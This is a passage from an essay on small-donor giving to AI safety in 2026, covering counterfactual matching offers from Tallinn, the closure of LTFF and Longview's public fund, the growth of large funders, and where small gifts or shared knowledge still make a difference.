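Donors should also ask what matching money would have done without them. Suppose someone promises to match a $1,000 gift dollar for dollar, and there is a 90% chance that they would have given their $1,000 to the same project anyway. The gift then brings the project an expected $1,100 and takes an expected $100 from wherever else the matcher would have given. If the chance is 20%, the project gains an expected $1,800 and other causes lose $800. In both cases charity as a whole gains only the donor's $1,000, because a match creates new giving only if the matcher would otherwise have kept the money.

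The SFF match for AI Safety Camp probably moved money within AI safety, since Tallinn gives away tens of millions of dollars a year in the field. Donors therefore have a good reason to use the match only if they think the camp is better than SFF's typical grant.

Tallinn has made two other offers of this kind in 2026. He pledged $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders gave $10 million. The tentative list of funders at the launch already included at least $14.3 million from others, so a new donor's gift would not have brought in any of Tallinn's money. For a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect each other's security, he promised $5 million outright and up to $5 million more at a rate of 1:2. This seems to mean one dollar for every two from others, because the prize would then reach its advertised maximum of $20 million. A $1,000 gift would add $500 of Tallinn's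 money, which he might otherwise have spent on other AI safety work.

Offers to small donors are often less specific. Founders Pledge (2026), which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has a page about AI grantmaking with a banner inviting readers to "Double your donation this Giving Season". Readers who know what happens to unused matching money can work out whether their gift counts double.

### What changed in 2026

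Two of the main funds through which small donors could delegate have stopped accepting new gifts. LTFF closed in August after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Three-quarters of its remaining $3.7 million or so is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up in its place. The new fund accepts gifts of any size and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. As of November 1 none of its grants were public, so donors have little to judge it by except its staff and plans.

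Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview reported that the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Its closure notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that a public fund needs sustained attention and that Longview is better suited to advising major donors. The notice directs small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, run by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a share of their income to effective charities.

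But that fund had relied on the two that are closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says the organization approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It is holding most or all of the money received since October until it evaluates more funds in early 2027. It lists the Transformative AI Fund on its site but does not yet recommend it. Individuals who prefer to research charities themselves also have less help, because Mowshowitz didn't have time to update his long annual guide to nonprofits this season.

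Meanwhile, funders who want larger donors have grown quickly. The table uses Manifund's estimates of AI safety giving.

| Where individuals can give | Donors it is looking for | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Anyone | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF in 2025) | Anyone | $1.2M | $4M |
| Lightcone Commons | People with some real chance of giving $50,000 in a round | Not yet open | $45M |
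| Longview's private funds and advice | Over $100,000 | $60M | $200M |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $250,000 a year | $409M | $1B |

The total for all the funders Manifund tracks has roughly tripled, although Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure also covers other catastrophic risks. The share from the two funders in the table that are open to everybody fell from a little over 1% to well under 1%.

Funding will probably increase. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and its co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next increase depended on two companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic has since completed its own. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion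 a year to planned philanthropy across all causes. As large funders' budgets grow, q rises for the projects they like, so a small gift to one of those projects does less.

### What a small gift can still do

EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs, and that many institutions don't make grants that small. An individual's donation is more likely to decide whether a smaller proposal gets funded. If the total of other people's offers is equally likely to be any amount up to twice the minimum, a $1,000 offer adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a $5,000 minimum, but only about three to the chance of reaching a $15,000 minimum.

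But institutions have started to make small grants too. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 1, averaging about $3,000. Applying takes around 15 minutes and the average decision takes five days. An ordinary AI safety project that needs $3,000 now has a good chance of getting it there, so a private gift to it is more likely than a year ago to replace money it would have received anyway. A gift will do more for projects that BlueDot won't consider, or that institutions have turned down for legal or reputational reasons.

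Donors with first-hand knowledge can help a project by sharing what they know as well as by giving money. If a detailed comment from a former colleague made the regrantor in the $40,000 example five percentage points more likely to fill the gap, the project would gain an expected $2,000, even if the colleague gave nothing. The colleague could then give their $1,000 to a project that no regrantor is considering.

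Small donors can also pool their money in a fund. Longview's public fund took in $1.5 million in 2025, more than three times the highest plausible estimate for all gifts under $1,000 on Manifund that year, though some of the fund's money may have come from larger donors. The fund made six grants that year, and its staff checked how likely each organisation was to get the money elsewhere, which someone giving $690 could hardly do alone.
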